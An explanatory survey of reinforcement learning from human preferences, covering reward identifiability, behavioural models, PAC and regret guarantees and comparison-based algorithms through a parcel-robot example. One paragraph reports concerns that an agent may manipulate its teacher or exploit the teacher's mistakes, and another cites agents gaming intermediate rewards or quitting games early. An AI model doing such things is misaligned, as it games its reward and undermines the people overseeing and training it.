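# Formal guarantees and empirical performance in value-aligned reinforcement learning

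## Reinforcement learning from human preferences, and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a good rule for calculating the reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning does not need such a rule. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many such choices to work out what the agent should aim for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with independently introducing the idea in 2011. The more common term now, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also covers ratings, corrections and other kinds of answer.

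Some researchers support these methods by proving limits on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Others train agents in simulators or on physical robots and measure the results. Both groups use the word "aligned", but they may mean different things by it.

### A robot with two routes

A robot carries parcels from a depot to an office along one of two corridors, a short one with a wet floor or a long dry one. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (here, the robot's possible positions), actions (its available moves), transition probabilities (how likely each move is to lead to each next position, since the wheels may slip) and a reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A full run from depot to office is a trajectory, a short piece of it is a segment, and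 the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many papers discount later rewards so that they count for less in the sum, but this example does not.

Suppose the person in charge assigns a value of 8 to a delivery, −1 to each step of delay, and −5 to a wet parcel. The dry route takes five steps, so its return is 8 − 5 = 3. The wet route takes two steps but wets the parcel, so its return is 8 − 2 − 5 = 1. These values make up the true reward, a function that is assumed to express what the person wants and that the agent never observes.

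If an engineer wrote a reward that accounted for the delivery and the delay but forgot the water, the wet route would earn 6 and the dry one 3. A well-trained robot would then take the wet route and deliver wet parcels, even though the learning algorithm had worked perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues collect similar real cases, including agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

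### From comparisons to a learned reward

In the preference-based version the person watches a wet run and a dry run and says which is better. That answer is a comparison. To get from comparisons back to numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one trajectory depend on the difference between the two returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

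With returns of 3 for the dry run and 1 for the wet one, this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Under the model, the person would pick the dry run about 88 times in 100. If the two returns were equal, the person would pick each run half the time.

Learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer the difference in returns from the person's choices. If the person picks the dry run 88 times out of 100, the difference that makes those answers most likely is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or 1.99. Fitting a neural network to thousands of pairs in the same way produces the learned reward, which then replaces the true reward in training.

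Since only the difference between returns enters the formula, the model predicts the same answers for returns of 103 and 101 as for 3 and 1. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as identifiability up to a shift. This does not matter for choosing between two routes. However, the model also uses the size of the difference to represent how reliably the person answers. Multiplying every reward by ten keeps the routes in the same order, but the model then predicts almost no wrong answers. As a result, a careless judge with strong preferences can produce the same record of answers as a careful judge with weak ones.

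In practice the steps form a loop, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe in general form. The algorithm selects pairs of segments, asks the person to compare them, refits the learned reward, trains the policy on it for a while, and adds the new behaviour to the pool from which it draws the next pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that the fitting step optimises the learned reward for predicting comparisons, while the policy uses it to decide how to act, so a function that predicts comparisons well can still lead to a poor policy.

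### What "aligned" means

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give the definition that makes the word precise enough for a theorem. Write V(s) for the return that a policy can expect, under the true reward, when it starts from state s, and V*(s) for the best that any policy could expect from there. The policy is epsilon-value-aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

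A robot that starts at the depot and takes the wet route loses 2, so it meets the definition only if epsilon is at least 2. Alignment is exact when epsilon is zero.

This condition is demanding because it applies to every state, whereas many theorems about learning average over the states in which the agent starts. Suppose the robot starts from a disused loading bay on one day in a hundred, and its policy loses 50 from there but behaves perfectly on all other days. Its average loss is 0.5, so it would satisfy an averaged bound with epsilon set to 1 but fall far short of Brown and colleagues' definition. Epsilon is also in units of reward, so a loss of 0.5 is minor when a delivery is worth 8 but serious if someone has rescaled the rewards to make a delivery worth 1.

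"Aligned", then, means near-optimal under a reward assumed to represent the person's wishes. Brown and colleagues are open about this and define values only "in the reinforcement learning sense". The definition does not address whether the reward does represent those wishes. It also does not account for a person who changes their mind, or for effects on others, such as the cleaner who mops up after the robot, unless the reward includes them. Finally, it lets the agent offset any finite penalty with enough reward elsewhere, so such a penalty does not express that a person would never accept a certain act, whatever the benefit.

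The feedback can also go wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues report concerns from the debate over these methods that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, and that it may learn to exploit mistakes in the teacher's judgement. Either would raise the learned reward without raising the true return.

### The kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem that bounds an algorithm's error or behaviour when the theorem's assumptions hold. The literature on preference-based agents contains several kinds of guarantee, which are easy to confuse because papers call them all "provable".

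| Kind of guarantee | What is true if the assumptions are |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Unlimited feedback of the given type would single out the true reward, up to changes that the theorem names. |
| Sample complexity | A stated number of comparisons or environment steps suffices for a policy within epsilon of the best, with a stated probability. |
| Regret | The reward lost over the whole course of learning, compared with the best policy, stays below a stated limit. |
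| Convergence of an optimiser | Repeated updates approach a solution of a stated optimisation problem, at a stated rate. |
| Constraint satisfaction | The expected amount of something unwanted, such as collisions, stays within a set limit. |
| Correctness of a test | Misaligned agents pass, and aligned agents fail, with no more than stated probabilities. |

Sample complexity results are usually PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines this to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of optimal after at most N episodes. For an agent that explores an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and that sees its rewards, the worst-case number of episodes needed grows as SAH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. For a toy warehouse with 100 squares,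 four moves, 20 steps per delivery and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the formula gives 12.8 million deliveries for ε = 0.5, or 24 years at one delivery a minute. The bound covers the hardest MDP of that size. Most warehouses are easier, but the theorem does not show how much easier.

When the reward is hidden, an agent learns by taking steps in its environment and requesting comparisons from people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, count the steps and comparisons separately because human answers usually cost more. A method that needs few of one may need impractically many of the other.

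Regret measures the reward lost during learning. If the delivery robot takes the wet route on 20 of its first 100 days, losing 2 each time, its regret is 40. A sample-complexity bound would not count those 20 wet parcels as long as the final policy was good. Steier therefore treats regret as a measure for settings that tolerate occasional mistakes, and gives clinical trials as an example of one that does not.

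Chen and colleagues convert one bound into the other by running the learner and then picking one of the policies it used at random. The robot's average loss is 40/100 = 0.4 a day, so by Markov's inequality the chance of drawing a policy that loses 2 or more is at most 0.4/2, or 20%. Some algorithms also have a direct bound on the final policy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove both a regret bound and such a "last-iterate" bound for learning from trajectory comparisons, assuming that a subroutine can solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problems that arise.

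The strength of a convergence theorem depends on what the updates converge to. An optimiser may settle on a policy that no small change improves but that is still far from the best one. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, prove convergence for a method that uses comparisons only to estimate which of two policies has the higher value, then steps in the better direction. The number of samples and comparisons it needs grows polynomially. It does not require knowing the function that links returns to answers, so it does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model being correct.

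Constraints call for the same sort of reading. A limit of one wet parcel per hundred, on average, permits the one.

All of these theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. Nearly every theoretical result that Kaufmann and colleagues survey assumes that rewards have a known bound and that the family of models the algorithm considers includes the true reward, pattern of human answers or transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues give a small example of why a further condition is necessary. One policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and nothing otherwise, while another earns 0.01 every time. The first is ten times better on average, yet a flawless judge who compares single runs will prefer the second nine times out of ten, and more such comparisons only make the wrong answer look more certain. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that a better policy wins more than half of its comparisons,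 by a margin at least proportional to its lead in value. Steier advises practitioners to verify assumptions before relying on any bound, and warns that theorems for rewards and transitions that are linear in known features give misleading confidence when applied to the features of an arbitrary deep network.

### Coverage

Many guarantees depend on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a new policy will visit. Coverage matters because an agent that learns from a fixed dataset can only learn about behaviour that the dataset contains. In theorems, the concentrability coefficient measures coverage. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines this coefficient for any policy as the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the data contain it.

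If the route is the only decision and one in twenty logged runs took the dry corridor, the coefficient for the dry-route policy is 20. If none did, it is infinite. According to *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, a large coefficient makes it difficult to learn about the policy from the dataset.

Thin coverage slows learning and can also cause a loss that persists as the dataset grows. Chen and colleagues describe a case with two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, where all but one of the noisy records are of the good option. An algorithm that picks the option with the higher recorded average still loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however many records there are, because the single record of the bad option may have been a lucky one. Subtracting a penalty from the recorded averages of options with few records prevents this, and the number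 of records needed then grows in proportion to the coefficient. With a coefficient of 20, the dry-route policy needs about twenty times as much data as it would if every logged run had been dry.

Theorems differ in how much coverage they require. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, contrasts coverage of everything that any policy might reach, which is hard to satisfy, with coverage of a single good policy. A real dataset is far more likely to meet the weaker condition, but nobody can check it exactly. Steier notes that the coefficient depends on the optimal policy, which the learner is still trying to find, so practitioners use estimates instead.

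### The kinds of evidence

Most experiments use a simulator and replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparison queries from the benchmark's own reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, test their method this way on eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each and, in the manipulation tasks, 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Because the experimenters know the true reward, they can measure directly how much of it the agent obtains, and they can repeat the run as often as they like. However, they test only whether the algorithm recovers a reward from answers that the same reward generated. Some experimenters add artificial faults, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes random answers, flipped answers and a bias towards the end of a segment, but these faults still reflect a programmer's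 assumptions about how people err.

Real people judging simulated behaviour can expose errors that no programmer thought of. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with scripted and human preference judgements on seven simulated datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted judgements and 75.5 with human ones, but the difference varied by task. On one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, while on a hopping task it rose slightly. The benchmark supplied the scores in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the walking score fell because people judged badly or because they wanted a different gait from the one the benchmark rewards.

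What the experimenters told the labellers also matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that labellers in practice cannot see the true reward, and its experiments found that people trained to follow a particular preference model gave answers that fitted that model better. A good fit in a study with trained subjects is therefore weak evidence that the model fits untrained people.

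Trials on physical robots involve friction, imperfect sensors and objects that are not where the simulator put them. The evidence they provide depends on which part of the process took place on the hardware. Cao and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and then ran them on a Franka Panda robot arm without further training. Their trial is evidence that the behaviour survives the move to a real arm, but it provides little evidence about learning from comparisons of the arm's own movements. Physical trials are also slow, so researchers usually run few of them and can miss rare failures. A robot that fails once in a hundred deliveries has an 82% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. A success rate also measures only how often the robot finishes the task, and nobody can calculate an epsilon from it without knowing the true reward.

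Errors made early in building such an agent carry through to the end, which is a reason to take the steps in order. The builder first decides what to ask the person and how to model the answers. The builder then learns a reward from those answers, relying on a proof, benchmark results or both, and optimises a policy against that reward. An agent that works alongside a person may have to infer that person's goal while it helps. The later steps are handling moral rules and competing values that a single set of comparisons does not capture, training on a physical robot, and finally testing whether the trained agent is aligned.

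## Choosing the feedback and a model of the person who gives it

A builder can learn what a person wants by watching them do the task or by asking them to compare examples of it. Inverse reinforcement learning means learning a reward from demonstrations. Both approaches need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's wishes lead to their actions or answers. The Bradley-Terry model is one example. Even if the behavioural model is right, many different rewards may fit the feedback. If it is wrong, the algorithm may learn a reward that does not match the person's wishes at all.

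### Why behaviour does not fix a reward

Suppose an engineer watches a human courier carry parcels from the depot to the office, and the courier takes the dry corridor every time. With the values from the delivery example, the dry route returns 3 and the wet route returns 6 minus the penalty for a wet parcel, so the dry route is best whenever that penalty is above 3. The courier's behaviour fits the true penalty of 5, but it fits 4 or 5,000 equally well. It even fits a reward of zero for everything, because every route is then equally good. Watching the courier for another year would not help the engineer choose between these rewards, since the dry route is optimal under all of them.

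Ng and Russell acknowledged this ambiguity when they formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward leave each kind of feedback the same, and so can't be detected even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

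The simplest change is scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If one square in the wet corridor has a potential of 10 and there is no discounting, the robot gains 10 on entering the square and loses 10 on leaving it, so the return of a complete delivery stays the same. A further change, S′-redistribution, alters how the reward for an action depends on where the action leads, while keeping its average fixed. Suppose a step leads half the time to a dry square worth 0 and half the time to a puddle worth −4. The average is −2. It is also −2 if the dry square is worth −10,000 and the puddle is worth 9,996.

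| Unlimited feedback of this kind | Differences in reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Any that leave the best actions the same |
| A noisily optimal policy (Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, defined below) | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that the agent cannot reach |
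| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Scaling, rewards for transitions that cannot happen and, in some MDPs, further changes that keep individual rewards in the same order |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who makes mistakes provides more information than a perfect one, because the error rate shows how far apart two returns are, while perfect answers show only which is higher.

The result for noisy segment comparisons assumes that the learner knows exactly how noisy the answers are, sees every pair often enough to measure the error rate, and can compare segments of different lengths. Many datasets pair only segments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that this shift can change the best policy when some runs are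 longer than others. If the delivery robot's learned reward is 1 too low at every step, the return of the five-step dry route falls from 3 to −2 and that of the two-step wet route from 1 to −1. The robot then takes the wet route, although its learned reward predicts every comparison in the dataset as well as the true reward does.

### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the feedback leads to the same behaviour in the intended use. An engineer who only wants the robot to copy the courier in the same building does not need to know whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy for the environment the feedback came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not show whether a gamble is worth taking.

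If the robot moves to a building where the dry route takes nine steps, the dry route returns −1 under the true reward and the wet route returns 1, so the person would accept a wet parcel. A robot that had learned a penalty of 5,000 would still take the dry route.

Much smaller changes can also cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the feedback cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, it puts no limit on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment. For example, if the new floor is slightly more slippery, the step that led to a puddle half the time might now do so 51% of the time. Its true average reward falls from −2 to −2.04. Under the alternative reward, which fitted the original data equally well, it rises from −2 to about 198, so the robot would seek out that step. This is a concern for anyone who learns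 a reward in a simulator and uses it on a physical robot, because a simulator never matches the real world exactly.

The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the true reward depends only on the current state and the action, the builder can restrict the learned reward to that form and avoid the problem. Noisy segment comparisons also avoid it in the ideal case, because they determine the reward of every possible transition separately. For demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments. Combining kinds of feedback helps only if their ambiguities differ, and within one environment most kinds have similar ambiguities.

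### Errors in the model of the person

All of this assumes that the person behaves as the model describes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the person does not. They consider the behavioural models that most inverse reinforcement learning uses. The optimal model assumes that the person takes only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer, so that the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the best return that the person can still expect after taking a, and β sets how strongly they favour better actions. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the person maximises

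E[Σ γᵗ (R + αH)],

where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the person's choice at each step and α is the weight that they give to it.

In Skalse and Abate's framework, a person has a true reward R* and turns it into behaviour by some process g. The algorithm assumes a different process f and infers a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate study how far that reward can be from R*. Their 2023 paper counted two rewards as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance from 0 to 1 that ignores scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The ordinary numerical distance would be misleading because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank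 policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance.

The assumed model f is ε-robust to g if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. (The definition also requires that f would do as well on data it describes correctly, and that f can explain any behaviour g produces.) For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, this holds exactly when

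g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is a transformation that moves no reward by more than ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different wishes. If a habit or mistake looks like a large difference in wishes, the algorithm will learn the wrong wishes. The optimal model fails for small ε whatever g is, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

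The condition is hard to meet because very different rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour. If a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 takes the dry route 50.5% of the time, the algorithm infers that the dry route is better by 0.02. At 49.5%, it infers the opposite reward, with the wet route better by 0.02. A limited sample could easily produce this one-point difference in frequency by chance. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour may be off by any amount, however small. Fixing the size of the reward does not help, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of that size without affecting behaviour.

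A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose the algorithm assumes 0.99 and the person's true discount factor is 0.98. Potential shaping that has no effect on behaviour at 0.99 leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at 0.98. If the loading bay has a potential of 1,000, the robot gets a bonus of 10 each time it enters the bay, which is more than the 8 for a delivery. Since the potential can be any size, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three behavioural models has a guarantee below 0.5 when the discount factor is slightly wrong, or when the transition probabilities are, as with the slippery floor. By contrast, an error of any size in β or α leaves the ranking of policies correct.

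These worst-case results show that some rewards lead to large errors, but they don't estimate how often such rewards occur in practice. A builder who can rule out extreme rewards in advance may get better guarantees, provided the true reward is not among those ruled out. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors and more accurate ones reduced them, which is a reason to include known features of human behaviour, such as risk aversion. Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward is less promising, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that selects simple explanations can always choose degenerate ones, which fit the data but get the person's wishes wrong.

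### How people judge segments

Comparisons involve a similar choice of model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, with R as the sum of the rewards inside each segment. In shorthand, P(A preferred to B) = logistic(R(A) − R(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their model uses the regret of a segment, which is the return that its actions give up compared with the best available actions:

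regret(A) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over the steps of A

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

This is regret within one piece of behaviour, as opposed to the reward that an algorithm loses while learning.

In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the agent might move two squares towards the goal in one segment and two squares away from it in another. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first segment.

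To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online to judge how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small values. Subjects learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. They measured each model's prediction error by cross-entropy, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean that the models gave people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 0.54 and 0.57, so regret did better but left most of the variation unexplained.

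The difference mattered more for small datasets. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from about 18 to 90 of these preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch the model produced policies worse than acting at random.

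Further evidence suggests that people do not simply add up rewards. Cao and colleagues showed five volunteers the return of each segment above its animation, as a tiebreaker, and report comparisons in which most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. With so few labellers, this is only an illustration, and perhaps neither model captures a dislike of clumsy movement. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret idea to language models, on the grounds that people often favour unfinished work that has earned no reward yet but seems likely to turn out well.

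The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that the judge can recognise optimal behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know the optimal policy, and assume only that people can estimate how well the policy they are watching will do next. The grid study also had no random transitions. Without them, regret is equivalent to the change in expected return, which is the segment's rewards plus the value of its final state minus the value of its first. The two measures differ when transitions are random. For example, buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one, but the winning ticket has a much better change in expected return.

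A builder can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the same kind of delivery task. Training people to follow a preference model worked for both the summed-reward model and the regret model, with ten subjects per group. When subjects then judged an unfamiliar task, only the summed-reward training had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the other group. Even so, untrained subjects' answers fitted the regret model better than the trained subjects' answers fitted the summed-reward model. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

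Answers that fit the preference model better did not always produce a better reward function. Subjects trained to compare behavior by summed reward did so closely in the original task, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to comparatively poor policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* attributes this to the ambiguity left by comparisons of summed reward.

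### When a perfect judge favours the worse policy

In Xu and colleagues' two-policy example, the safe policy always earns 0.01, while the risky policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. The risky policy is better on average, earning 0.1, but a judge who compares single runs without error usually prefers the safe one. A judge with some Bradley-Terry noise can favor the risky policy instead. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies directly to these returns, the judge barely distinguishes 0 from 0.01 but notices the 1, so the risky policy wins 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.4975, or about 52% of comparisons. With much less noise, the safe policy again wins most comparisons.

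Perfect judgements can also form a cycle. Xu and colleagues prove this with three policies:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| B | 0.02 always | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

B beats A whenever A misses its prize, which is 80% of the time. C beats B 60% of the time. A beats C whenever C gets 0, and also when both win their prizes, so it wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%, of the time. Each policy therefore loses to one of the others more than half the time, and an algorithm that looks for a policy that beats every other will not find one. C is the best on average, but no number of further comparisons of single runs would show that.

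Xu and colleagues rule out such cycles with an assumption about how often better policies win. They show that the assumption holds if the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in returns. It also holds if transitions are deterministic and the judge picks the higher return with a fixed accuracy above one half. A judge who followed the regret model would avoid the cycle too, because C's opening choice has zero regret whatever its outcome. But that judge would need to know the odds, which are not visible in a single run.

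Showing people more runs at a time is a simpler remedy. If the judge compares the totals of ten runs, the risky policy in the two-policy example wins whenever it has succeeded at least once, which happens 65% of the time.

### What to check before trusting a model

Some checks need no data. If runs can differ in length, the builder should include comparisons between segments of different lengths or make every run equally long. If outcomes depend on luck, judgements of single runs may favour the wrong policy. If the robot will work somewhere other than where people gave the feedback, a reward that produces good behaviour in the original setting is not enough.

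A small pilot can then test the behavioural model. The builder can teach labellers a known reward, as Knox and colleagues did, and see which model best predicts answers it was not fitted to. Asking the same people to compare A with B, B with C, and C with A would reveal any cycles in their preferences. But good predictions do not settle which reward is right, because rewards that the feedback cannot distinguish predict it equally well. It is therefore worth refitting the reward with a slightly different discount factor or transition probabilities. If the resulting policy changes a lot, the data have not determined the policy. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other sources, and considering optimisers that allow for error in the reward.

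Many practitioners would reply that an approximate model is usually good enough, and there is some support for this. With enough data, both models in the grid study led to near-optimal policies. In theory, assuming that people judge by summed reward can also work when they actually judge by regret. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage of each action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as reward, a mistake that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes in defence of the simpler model.

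That defence holds only in the environment where people gave their answers. In the first building, choosing the wet corridor has an advantage of −2. A robot that treats this number as a reward will keep avoiding the wet corridor in the building with the nine-step detour, even though the person would prefer the wet corridor there by 2.

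## Learning from comparisons with a proven limit on error

A builder who has chosen to use comparisons still needs an algorithm that turns them into a policy. The first such algorithm with a regret guarantee appeared in 2019. Later work has extended the theory to limited numbers of comparisons, large state spaces and data that someone else collected, but these extensions usually require a new assumption.

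### Posterior sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe to be the first regret guarantee for an agent that learns from preferences. Their algorithm builds on Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that acts on a random guess drawn from everything the data still allow. It maintains one probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the reward for each action in each state. Each round has four steps:

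1. Draw two independent guesses at the transitions and rewards.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run both policies and ask the person which run was better.
4. Update both distributions.

While there is little data, the two guesses differ a lot and the delivery robot tries different routes. As more answers come in, the guesses and the routes converge.

Because a preference between two whole runs does not show which step made the difference, the algorithm counts how often each run took each action in each state and fits the rewards by linear regression on the difference between the two counts. If the runs differ only in their steps through a puddle, the preference is evidence about the reward there. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises linearly with the difference between its return and the other run's, rather than following the Bradley-Terry curve.

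For an MDP with S states and A actions, the regret after T steps approaches a rate of S√(2AT log A), with high probability. Since T is under the root, the average regret per step halves whenever T quadruples. But the result is asymptotic, and the theorem does not give the number of steps after which the formula holds. The proof shows that the estimated transition probabilities converge, but not how fast. Novoseller and colleagues consider this reasonable because the agent observes transitions directly and should learn them much sooner than the rewards. Xu and colleagues are less comfortable with it and point out that convergence could take time exponential in the length of a run.

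In simulations, the method did well on three small tasks and was competitive with an algorithm that had access to the true rewards. A version that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, a more flexible statistical model, often gave the best results, but it had no complete regret proof.

### A contest at every state

Xu and colleagues published the first finite-time guarantees in 2020. Their algorithms use dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner picks two of several options with random results and sees only which result was better. Good algorithms for that problem already existed, with proofs of how many comparisons they need.

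The simpler of the two new algorithms, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), requires a simulator that can place the agent in any state. It works backwards from the end of the run. At each state of the last step, it holds a dueling contest among the available actions and records the winner. It then moves one step earlier, where each contestant is an action followed by the winners already recorded, and the judge compares these continuations in pairs. By the time PPS reaches the depot, it has chosen an action for every state. Ordinary planning also works backwards, but it passes numerical values from step to step, and those values are unknown here.

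The proof uses the assumption, mentioned earlier, that better policies win more often. For any state s from which policy 1 has the higher value, Xu and colleagues write it as

P(a run of policy 1 beats a run of policy 2) ≥ 1/2 + C₀ [V₁(s) − V₂(s)],

where C₀ is a positive constant. To get their best bound they also assume strong stochastic transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

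### How many comparisons

Under these assumptions, PPS needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, where H is the number of steps in a run and returns lie between 0 and 1. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a permitted error of 0.1, that is about 16 million comparisons. The total loss stays within 0.1 if each of the 20 choices loses at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. Choosing among four actions at that accuracy takes about 4/0.005² = 160,000 comparisons, and this is repeated for each of the 100 states. At ten seconds per comparison, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 22 years.

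That figure leaves out several factors. One is log(S/δ), which is 7.6 if the builder accepts a 5% chance of failure. Another is 1/C₀². If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and outcomes are deterministic, C₀ is at most 0.23, which multiplies the count by about 19 or more. An action that leads by 0.005 then wins only about 50.1% of its duels, so identifying it takes very many duels. The figure also omits a numerical constant that the theorem does not specify.

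Xu and colleagues count the same position at two different times as two states, so 100 states means about five positions at each of 20 steps. A warehouse with 100 squares could need 2,000 states, which would raise the count to 320 million.

They also give a lower bound of order SA/ε², which is 40,000 comparisons in the example, or about 111 hours of answers. For any algorithm, there is some MDP of this size and some judge satisfying the assumptions for which the algorithm needs roughly that many comparisons. The two bounds differ by a factor of H², which is 400 in the example.

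Neither number predicts how many comparisons a particular task will need. The upper bound has to cover tasks where the competing actions are almost equally good in every state, but in a real building most wrong moves are obviously wrong. If the best action at every state won 70% of its duels, an algorithm that stopped once the winner was clear would need about 100 comparisons per state, or 10,000 in total. Many states also hardly matter, because a robot that acts well never visits them. The upper bound treats each state as a separate problem, so learning to avoid a puddle in one square doesn't help in the next. The lower bound does not rule out an easy task needing far fewer than 40,000 comparisons.

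In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved right or down across a four-by-four grid to the opposite corner. For an error of 0.1, the upper-bound formula gives about 115,000 comparisons. The experiment's largest budget was eight runs for each square other than the last, or 120 runs, enough for at most 60 comparisons. With a nearly error-free scripted judge, their algorithm almost always found the exact best policy.

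### Without a simulator

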